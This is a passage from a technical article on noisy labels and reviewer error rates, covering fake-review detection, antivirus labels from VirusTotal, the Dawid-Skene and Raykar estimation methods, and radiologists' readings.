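| Trained text classifier | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The first two judges had similar accuracies but quite different error rates, and the third was hardly better than chance. Three students are too few to say much about readers in general, but all three missed well over half of the fakes.

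The judges missed 70% of the fake reviews on average, but their majority vote missed 76%, because majority voting raises an error rate that is already above one half. It also halved the false flags, from an average of 16% to 8%. Calling a review fake if any judge flagged it made the miss and false-flag rates almost equal, using the same judges' verdicts. The crowd's verdicts on Twitter accounts were majority votes too, so a single worker probably missed somewhat fewer than 76% of the newer spambots.

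The choice of rule would greatly affect a detector trained on these verdicts. If error rates were constant within each class, a detector trained on any single judge's labels, or on the majority's, would never score a review above 0.5, so it would flag nothing at the usual cutoff. Under the same assumption, a detector trained on "any judge" labels would flag reviews whose true probability of being fake is above 0.47, close to the intended 0.5. It would need many labels, though, because they would be very noisy, with m + f at 0.79.

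Ott and colleagues trained the classifier in the table on the labels they had assigned when they gathered the reviews, not on the judges' verdicts. Its features were single words, pairs of words and counts of words in psychological categories. They tested it on hotels left out of the training data. The classifier's results cover all 800 reviews and the judges' cover only 160, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

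### Truth bias

Ott and colleagues attribute the judges' pattern to *truth bias*, the tendency to judge a statement truthful more often than deceptive. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, is the standard evidence for this bias. Most of the judges watched or listened to strangers, typically for less than a minute each. On average, they correctly classified 61% of truths and 48% of lies. If lies count as the malicious class, the miss rate m is 0.52 and the false-flag rate f is 0.39.

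Judges do miss lies more often than they disbelieve truths, but the difference is modest, and it was much larger among Ott's judges. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mainly in how suspicious their judges were, and much less in how well the judges could tell lies from truths.

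In the meta-analysis, nearly nine in ten samples of judges saw equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the meta-analysis with attention to this even mix, which affects overall accuracy. With the same error rates, judges would be right 60% of the time if a tenth of the statements were lies, and 49% if nine tenths were.

Readers of reviews trust too much, while malware analysts suspect too much. The mix of samples cannot explain this difference, because it was even in the review experiments and nearly even in the malware experiments. The groups' default assumptions are a more likely reason. Bond and DePaulo point out that people take most statements at face value and that calling one a lie is a serious accusation. Someone who opens a suspicious program in a malware test has no such reason to hesitate before calling it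 malicious. So whether reviewers miss malicious samples more often than they flag benign ones depends on the task as well as on the disguise.

### Labels that come from how a sample was made

Commissioned reviews are known to be fake, so labels assigned by construction have a miss rate of zero for that class, even on fakes that would fool every reader. These labels are very good for measuring a reviewer's miss rate, m, but they have two weaknesses as training data.

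The smaller problem with Ott and colleagues' dataset is that only half of its labels are certain. The researchers knew who had written the fakes, but they had to assume that the TripAdvisor reviews were honest. They chose popular hotels partly because these have less to gain from fake reviews. Any fake that got through their filters is a malicious sample labeled benign.

The larger weakness is that the two classes differ in more than honesty. In Ott's collection, paid workers who had never stayed at the hotel wrote the fakes, and TripAdvisor users who presumably had stayed there wrote the truthful reviews. A classifier can use any of these differences. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much such differences help a classifier. They asked people to write honest or dishonest reviews of phones they owned, had others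 invent reviews of phones they did not own, and added Amazon reviews by verified buyers.

| What differed between the two classes | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66–74% |
| Honesty and source of the text | 84–87% |
| All three | 88% |

The ranges cover positive and negative reviews. The data in the last row were collected in the same way as Ott's and give nearly the same accuracy as Ott's classifier. This suggests much of the 90% came from recognising where a text was written. The finding is based on phone reviews and a different algorithm, so the causes may contribute in different proportions for hotel reviews. The finding also somewhat weakens the comparison with human judges, who had no training examples from which to learn how the two sources differ.

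Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same method on reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants posted on Yelp, which hides suspicious reviews but lets the public read them. They trained and tested the classifier on equal numbers of hidden and visible positive reviews of popular hotels. It was 68% accurate, compared with 89% when they repeated Ott's experiment.

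The hidden reviews used much the same words as the visible ones, while the commissioned reviews had a noticeably different vocabulary. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that real spammers try harder to sound convincing. But Yelp's secret filter also makes mistakes, which would lower the measured accuracy too. For noise in the test labels to explain the whole drop, Yelp would have to be wrong about 27% of the reviews in each class, which nobody outside the company can rule out.

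Using reviewers' behaviour in place of their words raised accuracy to 86%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the detector may only have learned to imitate Yelp's filter if that filter also relies on behaviour. Soldner and colleagues object more generally that labels from a site's filter cannot support a detector better than the filter.

One study compared crowdsourced fake reviews with fake Amazon book reviews exposed by journalists, and found that the two kinds differed. A detector trained on crowdsourced fakes may therefore miss fakes posted on real sites, even if all its malicious labels are correct.

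Buying fakes from the people who normally sell them avoids part of this problem. Cresci and colleagues bought 3,351 fake followers from three online markets. They knew the accounts were fake because they had bought them as fakes, and other customers receive the same product. But this method misses fakes that aren't openly sold, such as a political campaign's private network, and the ones they bought were crude.

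### Reviews written by language models

Language models make both convincing fakes and construction labels easy to produce. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more. The prompts asked for varied lengths, a casual tone and occasional typing errors. Then 288 British adults judged all 50 reviews.

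The readers called 36% of the AI-written reviews fake, and 34% of the real ones. Their miss rate was therefore m = 0.64 and their false-flag rate f = 0.34, which add up to 0.98. These verdicts would be nearly useless as training labels, even though the readers were 67% confident on average. *The Turing test of online reviews* found a similar imbalance with restaurant reviews by GPT-4. Readers often mistook human reviews for AI-written ones, and mistook AI-written reviews for human ones even more often. Paying them for accuracy did not solve the problem.

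"AI-written" reviews are also not quite the same as "fake" ones. A customer may use a language model to write up an honest opinion, and a paid human can invent a hotel stay. A platform that wants to remove dishonest reviews would be training on the wrong distinction if it used "AI-written" as the label.

Many other tests report only one figure rather than separate values for m and f. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) is the closest to a test of AI-run accounts. It used simulated Reddit-style group discussions, and participants failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which accuracy was 50–52% on AI-written personal profiles, and training raised accuracy on other text to only about 55%.

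The same review cites an exception: people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific cues. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, familiarity with language models made no difference. The two results may be compatible, because few people in a representative sample write with a model daily, and a product review of 30 or 60 words gives readers much less evidence than an article.

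Meng and colleagues also gave the 50 reviews to seven language models from early 2025 or before. On average, the models caught 9% of the AI-written reviews and flagged 17% of the real ones. The model that had written the fakes recognised about 1% of them. The average rates give m + f = 1.08, so a developer who used the models as labellers would have done slightly better to reverse every verdict. With only 25 reviews in each class, the excess over 1 could be chance, but the labels show no sign of containing useful information.

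Readers' errors depended strongly on the star rating. Readers were more likely to flag a review with a high rating, whether it was real or fake, apparently because it seemed too good to be true. High ratings therefore raised f and lowered m, and low ratings did the reverse. The rating is also an obvious feature to give a detector. A detector trained on these readers' verdicts would learn to flag highly rated reviews more often, and it would tend to pass a fake one-star review planted by a competitor.

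## Antivirus engines as labellers

Most malware datasets get their labels from antivirus engines, because experts cannot examine millions of files. A researcher submits a file to VirusTotal, receives verdicts from about 70 engines, and must combine them into one label. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that described their method, 82 used a threshold t, labelling a file malicious if at least t engines flagged it. In 50 papers, t was 1. Ten papers relied on a few reputable engines, but the choice of engines varied between papers.

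Each engine acts as a reviewer with its own miss rate m and false-flag rate f, and the rule that combines the engines' verdicts has its own m and f too. Raising the rule's threshold t lowers its false-flag rate and raises its miss rate.

Antivirus companies have a commercial reason to prefer misses to false alarms. A product that deletes a customer's accounting program causes trouble at once, while the customer may never notice a missed virus. The VirusTotal data that Miller and colleagues used for their simulated reviewers are consistent with this preference. Among files with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. If engines tended to flag files too readily and drop the detections later, far more files would have lost detections.

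Some of the gains could still be false alarms that spread from one engine to another. The engines on VirusTotal also seem to flag files more readily than the products customers install. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 vendors' VirusTotal engines with the same vendors' desktop products on files known to be malicious or benign. The desktop product had higher precision for 26 vendors, and the VirusTotal engine caught more malware for 25.

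### Labels that improve with age

An engine's miss rate depends heavily on when the scan is run. Miller and colleagues cite a 2014 report by the security company Damballa, in which detection of malware rose from 66% within a day to 72% within a week and 93% within a month. The miss rate m therefore fell from 0.34 to 0.07 over the month.

Researchers often download labels long after the files first appeared, then use these mature labels for both training and testing. A security company has to train on whatever labels exist at the time. To measure how much difference this makes, Miller and colleagues trained a detector once with the labels available at the time and once with gold labels, which counted a file as malicious if at least four of 32 engines eventually flagged it. On the same test, training on the gold labels raised measured detection from 72% to 91% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

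They also tried two delays, with these results at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Training labels | Malware detected |
|---|---|
| Labels available at the time | 76% |
| Gold label four weeks after a file first appears | 80% |
| Gold label one week after a file first appears | 84% |
| Gold labels from the start | 92% |

The two middle figures are upper limits, since engines may take much longer than four weeks to recognise a file.

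The gap arises because attackers release many variants of the same program. If every engine misses the first variant, a training set that uses the labels available at the time marks it as benign, and the detector learns to classify the next one as benign too. Mature labels already mark the first variant as malicious, which makes later variants easier to detect in the test. Training only on files older than the test files does not solve this. With mature labels, doing so lowered measured detection by only about one percentage point compared with a random split.

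The 19 points also roughly measure how much the engines' early misses reduced a real detector's performance. Unlike the random errors of a simulated reviewer, these misses came from real engines and were mostly of new malware.

Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows programs daily for over a year. The programs were new to VirusTotal, and at least one engine had already flagged about half of them. The verdicts changed 2.6 million times. About two thirds of these changes were brief, with the engine typically reversing its verdict the next day. Most changes coincided with an engine update, but in 15% the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive days.

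With a threshold of one detection, 42% of the files would have been labelled malicious on some days and benign on others. A threshold of two would have reduced this to 3%, and any threshold from 2 to 31 kept it below 10%. A stable label can still be wrong, because malware that no engine ever detects is always labelled benign.

### Estimating error rates without correct labels

A threshold gives every engine the same weight. Better weights require each engine's m and f, which are normally measured on files of known class. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records in which several observers describe a patient whose true condition nobody has recorded. Their method treats the true condition as a hidden variable and estimates it together with the observers' error rates.

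For antivirus engines, let b be the base rate, and let engine j have a miss rate m_j and a false-flag rate f_j. Assume that these rates are constant and that, within each true class, the engines make their mistakes independently. The probability of a malicious file with a particular set of verdicts is then

M = b × (1 − m_j for every engine that flags it) × (m_j for every engine that passes it),

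and the probability of a benign file with the same verdicts is

B = (1 − b) × (f_j for every engine that flags it) × (1 − f_j for every engine that passes it).

When the file's true class is unknown, the probability of this set of verdicts is M + B. The method searches for the values of b, m_j and f_j that maximize the product of M + B over all files. If the true classes were known, the best values would be simple proportions, such as the share of malicious files that engine j passed. Because the classes are hidden, the method alternates between two steps.

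1. Estimate the classes. For each file, calculate the probability that it is malicious, q = M / (M + B).
2. Estimate the rates. Count each file as q of a malicious file and 1 − q of a benign one. The new b is the average q. The new m_j is the sum of q over the files that engine j passed, divided by the sum of q over all files. The new f_j is the sum of 1 − q over the files that it flagged, divided by the sum of 1 − q over all files.

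The formula for m_j in the second step comes from maximising a weighted log-likelihood. Let P be the sum of q over the files that engine j passed and D the sum over those it flagged. The terms containing m_j are P ln(m_j) + D ln(1 − m_j). The slope of their sum is zero when P / m_j = D / (1 − m_j), so m_j = P / (P + D). The same argument gives f_j. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and the process stops when the values settle.

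### One round by hand

Take three engines, each with m = 0.30 and f = 0.01, and a base rate of 0.20. One engine flags a file and the other two pass it. Then

M = 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0126

B = 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0078

and q = 0.0126 / 0.0204 = 0.62. The file is probably malware, although a majority vote would label it benign. The next table shows what to expect from 10,000 files.

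| Engines that flag the file | Malicious files | Benign files | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 7,762 | 0.7% |
| One | 378 | 235 | 62% |
| Two | 882 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Three | 686 | 0 | over 99.9% |

A majority vote misses 432 of the 2,000 malicious files and falsely flags 2 benign ones. Requiring only one detection misses 54 and falsely flags 237, which is 291 mistakes in total instead of 434. It does better because these engines miss malicious files (m = 0.30) far more often than they flag benign ones (f = 0.01). A detection therefore multiplies the odds of malware by 70 (0.70 / 0.01), while a pass divides them by only 3.3 (0.99 / 0.30), so it takes nearly four passes to cancel one detection.

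If the rates are unknown, the calculation can start from the majority vote, which labels 1,570 files malicious. Each engine labelled about 295 of these benign, so the first estimate of the miss rate m is 0.19. Each engine also flagged about 204 of the other 8,430 files, so the first estimate of the false-positive rate f is 0.024. The estimate of m is too low and the estimate of f is too high because the majority vote labels most of the malware with a single detection benign.

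With these estimates, a file with one detection has a 19% probability of being malware. The second round raises this to 27% and the third to 34%. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure", and here the probability passes 50% only in the ninth round and eventually reaches 62%.

Estimating the base rate and each engine's two error rates from verdicts alone requires at least three engines. Three engines' verdicts form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Two engines give only three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three engines, there is a second solution in which the malicious and benign classes are swapped, as in the twin worlds of Blanchard and colleagues. Starting the estimation from a majority vote usually leads to the sensible solution, provided that most engines are better than chance.

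When all engines have the same error rates, the method amounts to choosing the right threshold. When their error rates differ, it gives more weight to detections by engines that seldom flag benign files. Related methods estimate the reviewers' error rates and train the detector at the same time.

### Tests on VirusTotal verdicts

*Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) adapted this model to 279,327 programs from VirusTotal, using the engines' verdicts on each program to predict its later, more mature label. Even without correct labels to learn from, the model was consistently more accurate than every rule that calls a program malicious when at least k of n engines flag it.

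They then trained a logistic regression on the mature labels for a small random sample of programs. With 100 labelled programs, it detected 80% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 60% for the best threshold rule. But the mature labels also came from antivirus engines, so they have the same blind spot as Miller and colleagues' gold labels.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, list four assumptions behind the Kantchelian model. Two are the constant rates and independent mistakes already described. The other two are built into its prior distributions, which favour a base rate near 0.5 and engines with low f and high m. Such priors help exclude the solution with the classes reversed, but a base rate near 0.5 would be a poor guess for many real queues.

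Du and colleagues drop the priors and keep the other two assumptions. They calculate that, if those assumptions held, a majority vote of 50 engines that each miss 30% of malware would be almost perfect. The vote would be useless, however many engines took part, if each missed half or more. They advise using as many engines as possible, provided that each engine's m and f are below 0.5. In their VirusTotal data, they found no engine with both rates below 0.1.

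### Engines that repeat one another

Adding engines helps that much only if they make separate mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues found strong evidence that many do not. They grouped engines by how similarly their verdicts on each file changed over time. Sixteen of the 65 engines fell into five tight groups. The largest contained six engines, including BitDefender, GData and ESET-NOD32, and any two of them had nearly identical histories on about 98% of the files. Another group combined Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products. The other three groups were pairs of engines that shared an owner or underlying technology.

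Agreement alone does not disprove independence, because two accurate engines would agree on most files anyway. About half of these files also started with no detections, which makes agreement easy. The timing of verdict changes is stronger evidence against independence. In one example, five engines from the largest group changed their verdicts on a file at exactly the same times. Zhu and colleagues also found engines, such as F-Secure and AegisLab, that tended to change a verdict shortly after others did. These engines may copy others, or they may receive the same outside information more slowly.

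Shared mistakes make the Dawid-Skene method overconfident. Suppose that ten engines each have m = 0.30 and f = 0.01, but six of them are the same engine under different names. The six flag a file and the other four pass it. If the method treats the ten verdicts as independent, it gives the file a probability above 99.99% of being malware. The six verdicts are really one detection, and one detection against four passes gives a probability of 13%. The method also estimates error rates near zero for the six engines, because they always agree and so dominate its estimate of the truth.

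Zhu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to such redundant votes. That helps when the correlation comes from shared technology, but disguise can also make unrelated engines miss the same file. If 200 of the 2,000 malicious files in the earlier example were so well disguised that all three engines always passed them, the method would count nearly all 200 as benign. It would estimate a base rate of about 0.18 and an m of about 0.30, when the true values are 0.20 and 0.37. Reweighting the three engines can't correct these estimates, because none of their verdicts distinguishes the disguised files from harmless ones.

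The customary low thresholds make sense because most engines miss new malware together, and the first few detections are an early sign that others may follow. If 32 engines with the rates above made independent errors, a file would need eight detections before it was more likely to be malware than benign, and a file with four would have less than a one in ten million chance of being malware. Miller and colleagues nevertheless set the threshold at four, and their data on rising detection counts support a low number.

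### When the false flags are the larger problem

Engines can also wrongly flag the same benign files. Zhu and colleagues tested this with *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program's code to make it hard to read. Malware authors use it to hide, and legitimate companies use it to protect their products. The researchers made 120 new malicious files by obfuscating four known pieces of ransomware, and 80 new benign files by obfuscating a text editor and a simple sorting program. They also compiled 156 ordinary programs without obfuscation.

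Hardly any engine flagged the ordinary programs, but about three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of the obfuscated benign files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines with many false flags included several with high reputations, such as Microsoft and Symantec. They probably treated the obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

For ordinary benign software, any threshold from 2 to 15 detections worked well. When obfuscated benign files were included, precision above 95% required a threshold between 45 and 55, which caught only about half of the malware. The 200 obfuscated files came from six original programs, so the rates would probably differ for other software. The result still shows that f, like m, can vary greatly between kinds of file, and that a generally cautious vendor can still wrongly flag some kinds of benign program.

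### How newer datasets assign labels

Several recent datasets use two thresholds and discard the files between them. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They label a file benign if no engine detects it in a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if at least five engines with no known relationship to each other detect it. Engines that share an owner, a licensed product or a public data feed do not count as separate votes.

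This rule deals with two of the problems above, since it waits for labels to mature and reduces double counting. But discarding doubtful files makes the data easier to classify. In the three-engine example, suppose a dataset keeps files with no detections as benign and files with two or three as malicious. Fewer than 1% of its labels are wrong, but it leaves out the 378 malicious files with a single detection. These make up 19% of all the malware, and two of the three engines missed each one. A detector tested on the remaining files will look better than it would in use.

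To compensate, EMBER2024 includes a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no engine detected at first. These files are a much better test of how well a detector handles disguised malware. Even so, at least five unrelated engines had detected each of them by the final scan. Malware that fewer than five had detected by then was either discarded or labelled benign.

The choice of threshold for the malicious class is still partly subjective. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of four detections. The researchers had built several versions of a dataset with different thresholds, trained a classifier on each and compared the classifiers' performance. If each classifier was also tested on labels from its own version, this comparison favours labels that are easy to predict, which may not be the most accurate.

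Benign labels are harder to verify than malicious ones. In *Android Malware Detection with Weak Ground Truth Data*, DeLoach and colleagues point out that a malware label is much more precise than a benign one, because an app labelled benign may be undetected malware. This is the one-sided noise described earlier, with f close to 0. They therefore train on malicious and unlabelled apps and make no assumption about the benign labels.

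Attigah and Igbe (2026), in *MALET & Katalina*, similarly do not call a program benign just because no engine flagged it. Their macOS dataset contains 44,804 malicious programs, each flagged by at least five engines, and 44,457 that no engine flagged. After checking the unflagged programs for signs of a trustworthy origin, such as a developer's digital signature and Apple's own malware check, they rated only 25,835 of them (58%) as benign with high confidence. The other 18,622 are not necessarily malicious, since a harmless program can also lack a signature.

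Choosing benign files by their signatures creates a new problem, because 93% of the malicious programs in the same dataset are unsigned. A detector trained on the malicious programs and the high-confidence benign ones could score well just by checking for a signature, much as Hays and colleagues could separate bots from humans by looking for the word "earthquake".

The macOS data also contradict the assumption that an engine has a single miss rate for all malware. Attigah and Igbe examined 185 structurally identical malicious samples and found that the engines' detections were inconsistent for 143 of them. If an engine can catch a sample but miss a structurally identical copy, an attacker may need to change very little to avoid detection.

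### Why noise-tolerant training failed on malware

Developers can also accept that some labels are wrong and use a training method designed to tolerate them. Such methods have worked well on images and text. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *From Grim Reality to Practical Solution* (2023), tested eight of them on malware, two from each of four groups:

- methods that select the samples whose labels seem correct and ignore or play down the rest
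- methods that replace doubtful labels with the model's own predictions
- methods that change the loss so that wrong labels have less influence
- methods that estimate how often each class turns into each other class, then correct for it

Their main test used 6,674 Windows files, of which 500 were benign and the rest came from 11 malware families. At least three experienced analysts had examined every malicious sample, so the correct labels were unusually reliable. The researchers then replaced some labels with wrong ones that antivirus engines had actually given, until about 14% were wrong. The table shows results for plain training and three of the eight methods. Locky is the smallest family in the training data.

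| Training method | Overall accuracy | Locky files recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the noisy labels | 93.1% | 44% |
| Bootstrap (replaces labels) | 92.9% | 46% |
| MentorMix (selects samples) | 92.3% | 41% |
| Co-teaching+ (selects samples) | 87.4% | 2% |

None of the eight methods beat plain training on overall accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute this to some malware families having far fewer samples than others and some having very high shares of wrong labels. Those shares ranged from 0.2% for WannaCry to 75% for Gamarue.

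Locky had both problems, with only 57 training samples and 54% of their labels wrong. Co-teaching+ keeps the samples that the model already fits well, on the assumption that a label the model fits poorly is probably wrong. A model learns large families first, so it probably fit the few correct Locky labels as poorly as the wrong ones, and the method discarded both.

In a second test, on about 21,000 Android apps, MentorMix did improve on plain training, from 73.0% to 75.5%. But the labels treated as correct in that test came from a majority vote among engines, so some of them were probably wrong too.

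Wu and colleagues' method, MORSE, performed much better than the existing ones. It removes doubtful labels but keeps the files as unlabelled training data. It also gives extra weight to samples from small families, so that the large ones do not dominate. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a similar later system for Android malware, and attributes part of the difficulty to the large number of complex features in malware data.

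The task in these experiments was to name a file's family, so many of the errors confused one kind of malware with another. But the explanation should also apply to malicious and benign labels, since a new kind of disguised malware is also a small group with mostly wrong labels. Methods that treat surprising labels as likely errors could discard the few correct labels in that group.

Tests with random errors do not reveal this weakness. *CITADEL* (2025), a malware detector that is retrained as software changes, kept its F1 score (which combines precision and detection) above 88% when its developers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random. With 90% flipped, it still scored about 70%. At that flip rate, m + f is 1.8 and the labels are misleading, so the detector was probably getting correct information some other way.

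### Removing suspicious labels from Google Play data

In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (September 2026), Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd used data on 870,514 apps and tried to clean the labels before training. Each label records whether an app had disappeared from the store by a second visit. Developers sometimes withdraw harmless apps, which creates false flags, and Google may not yet have caught a spam app, which creates misses. These labels come from store removals rather than antivirus engines, but they have the same two kinds of error.

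Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran three programs that search for wrong labels. One looks for unusual apps, one for apps whose closest neighbours have the opposite label, and one for apps whose label contradicts a classifier's prediction. All three flagged 7,598 apps in common. Removing these apps did not improve the detector, nor did removing the larger set that each program flagged, and the more apps they removed, the further performance fell. They conclude that the programs can find and describe a small set of suspected mistakes, but that removing them doesn't help.

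The flagged apps seem to include real mistakes. Flagged apps appeared at less than half the expected rate among the removed apps that VirusTotal and a second scanner independently confirmed as bad. But flagged apps made up only 0.9% of the data, so dropping them could have changed little. The test labels also came from the store, so a detector would have scored better by repeating the store's errors.

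The search methods also overlook the misses that matter most. If Google had missed an entire kind of spam app, those apps would all have the "still in the store" label. Their closest neighbours would have the same label, and a classifier trained on the data would predict it. Two of the three programs would therefore not flag them, and the set of strongest suspects includes only apps that all three flag.

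## Medical readers with different sensitivities

Medical researchers have long reported sensitivity (1 − m) and specificity (1 − f) separately for people who read scans or test results. A tumour may be hard to see because it is small or hidden behind dense tissue, but it isn't designed to fool radiologists, and tumours don't change when radiologists learn to recognise them. A miss rate measured on last year's scans should therefore still be roughly right this year, unlike the crowd's miss rate for Twitter spambots.

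Medicine shares the problem of missing gold labels. A biopsy usually settles whether a lesion is cancer, but it is expensive and invasive. Developers of computer-aided diagnosis therefore often train detectors on the opinions of several radiologists, who disagree a good deal.

### Estimating the readers and the detector together

Dawid and Skene's method compares reviewers only with one another. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) also used each lesion's features, such as size and shape, and estimated the detector and the readers' error rates at the same time.

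Their detector is a logistic regression. For lesion i with features x_i, it gives the probability of cancer as

p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x_i)),

where w·x_i is a weighted sum of the features. The rest follows the model for antivirus engines, except that each lesion has its own p_i in place of a common base rate. Let A_i be the probability of the readers' verdicts if lesion i is malignant (the product of 1 − m_j for each reader who flags it and m_j for each who passes it), and B_i the matching product of f_j and 1 − f_j if it is benign. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product, over all lesions, of

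A_i × p_i + B_i × (1 − p_i).

The algorithm starts from the share of readers who flagged each lesion and then alternates between two steps.

1. Estimate the classes. For each lesion, calculate the probability of cancer given both the verdicts and the features, q_i = A_i p_i / [A_i p_i + B_i (1 − p_i)].
2. Estimate the rates and the detector. Count each lesion as q_i of a malignant one and 1 − q_i of a benign one, as in the Dawid-Skene method, both to update every m_j and f_j and to refit the logistic regression.

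No formula gives the best weights w directly, so the refit finds them in small numerical steps. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum of the likelihood, so Raykar and colleagues suggest trying several starting points. They also allow prior knowledge about a reader, which is added in the second step as if it came from extra cases. If a reader has missed 20 of 100 planted malignant samples, a team can add 20 to that reader's count of misses and 100 to the count of malignant lesions used for m_j.

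Suppose five readers have the rates that Raykar and colleagues gave their simulated radiologists.

| Reader | m | f | Weight of the reader's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| Novice 1 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| Novice 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Novice 3 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.5 |

A reader's weight is how much the log-odds of cancer rise when their verdict changes from benign to malignant. It equals ln[(1 − m) / m] + ln[(1 − f) / f]. Each expert has more weight than the three novices combined. If both experts flag a lesion and all three novices pass it, a majority vote labels it benign, but the five verdicts together multiply the odds of cancer by about 32. The posterior q_i is then 0.91 if the prior p_i is 0.24, roughly the share of cancers in the data, and 0.63 if p_i is 0.05.

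### What the features add

Suppose there are only two readers, and reader A flags 100 lesions that reader B passes. Their verdicts alone aren't enough to determine who is right. If the detector gives these lesions a probability of around 0.8, the second step counts most of them as misses by B. If the probability is 0.1, it counts most of them as false flags by A.

The argument is less circular than it looks. The detector learned from the same two readers, but it is a logistic regression with a few dozen weights, so it cannot memorise thousands of separate labels. It fits what similar lesions have in common, and mistakes unrelated to the features largely cancel out. A reader whose labels have little to do with the features therefore gets high estimated error rates and a low weight. However, the detector does learn mistakes that correlate with the features.

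With a single reader, the likelihood of a malicious label reduces to f + (1 − m − f)p_i, the flattened curve that an ordinary logistic regression cannot fit. The method of Raykar and colleagues can fit it because the extra parameters m and f set the curve's upper and lower limits. But with only one reader, the estimates depend entirely on the true probabilities following a logistic curve, so using several readers is much safer.

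### Mammograms and breast MRI

Raykar and colleagues tested the method on lesions with biopsy results, which they used only for comparison. The mammogram data contained 497 malignant and 1,618 benign regions, each with 27 features and verdicts from simulated radiologists. The MRI data contained 28 malignant and 47 benign lesions, with verdicts from four real radiologists. The table shows each detector's AUC against the biopsies.

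| Data and readers | Trained on biopsies | Joint method | Trained on majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2 experts and 3 novices | 0.915 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Mammograms, 1 expert and 7 novices | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Breast MRI, 4 radiologists | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.828 |

On the mammograms, the joint method recovered nearly all the performance that majority voting lost. It also beat a two-stage procedure that first estimated the labels from the verdicts alone and then trained the detector on them (0.905 against 0.884), so the features helped. However, the simulated readers matched the model's assumptions exactly, so these results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. Each reader's two error rates were also similar.

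The MRI test is more realistic but small. With 28 malignant lesions, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, as large as the gap between the joint method and majority voting. The radiologists rated each lesion from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), and Raykar and colleagues also combined these full ratings. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a flag, the majority rating missed 8 of the 28 cancers (29%) and flagged 15% of the benign lesions. The model's combined rating missed 4 cancers (14%) and flagged 17% of the benign lesions. The majority rating therefore missed cancers more often than it flagged benign lesions, even though no one had disguised the cancers to look benign.

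### How many readers it takes

Without features, all the information must come from the verdicts, which requires at least three readers, as it did with antivirus engines. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) count 2R + 1 unknowns for R readers and 2^R − 1 independent frequencies among their 2^R possible verdict patterns.

| Readers | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
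|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Labels from two readers may not be enough to determine each reader's error rates. In an example adapted from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026), half of 1,000 cases are malignant. Both readers flag 310 cases, both pass 310, and each flags 190 that the other passes. If each reader has the same error rate in both classes, the rates for readers A and B could be 20% and 30%, 10% and 35%, or 35% and 10%. All three pairs give the same counts, and more cases would not help to choose between them.

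Having three readers avoids this problem because each pair supplies a separate comparison. The quantity d_j = 1 − m_j − f_j measures how well reader j separates the classes, and b is the base rate. The covariance of two readers' verdicts, which measures how much more often they flag the same case than they would by chance, is b(1 − b) × d_j × d_k. Three readers give three such products, and a similar three-way quantity, b(1 − b)(1 − 2b) × d_1 × d_2 × d_3, gives the base rate. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, adds the condition that no reader's table of error rates is singular, because equal numbers of equations and unknowns do not guarantee a solution. With two classes, m + f must therefore not equal 1 for any of the three readers.

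Walter and Irwig applied the three-reader model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw no thickening in 1,513 of the men and saw it in 34.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, estimated by the model | 24% | 36% | 25% |
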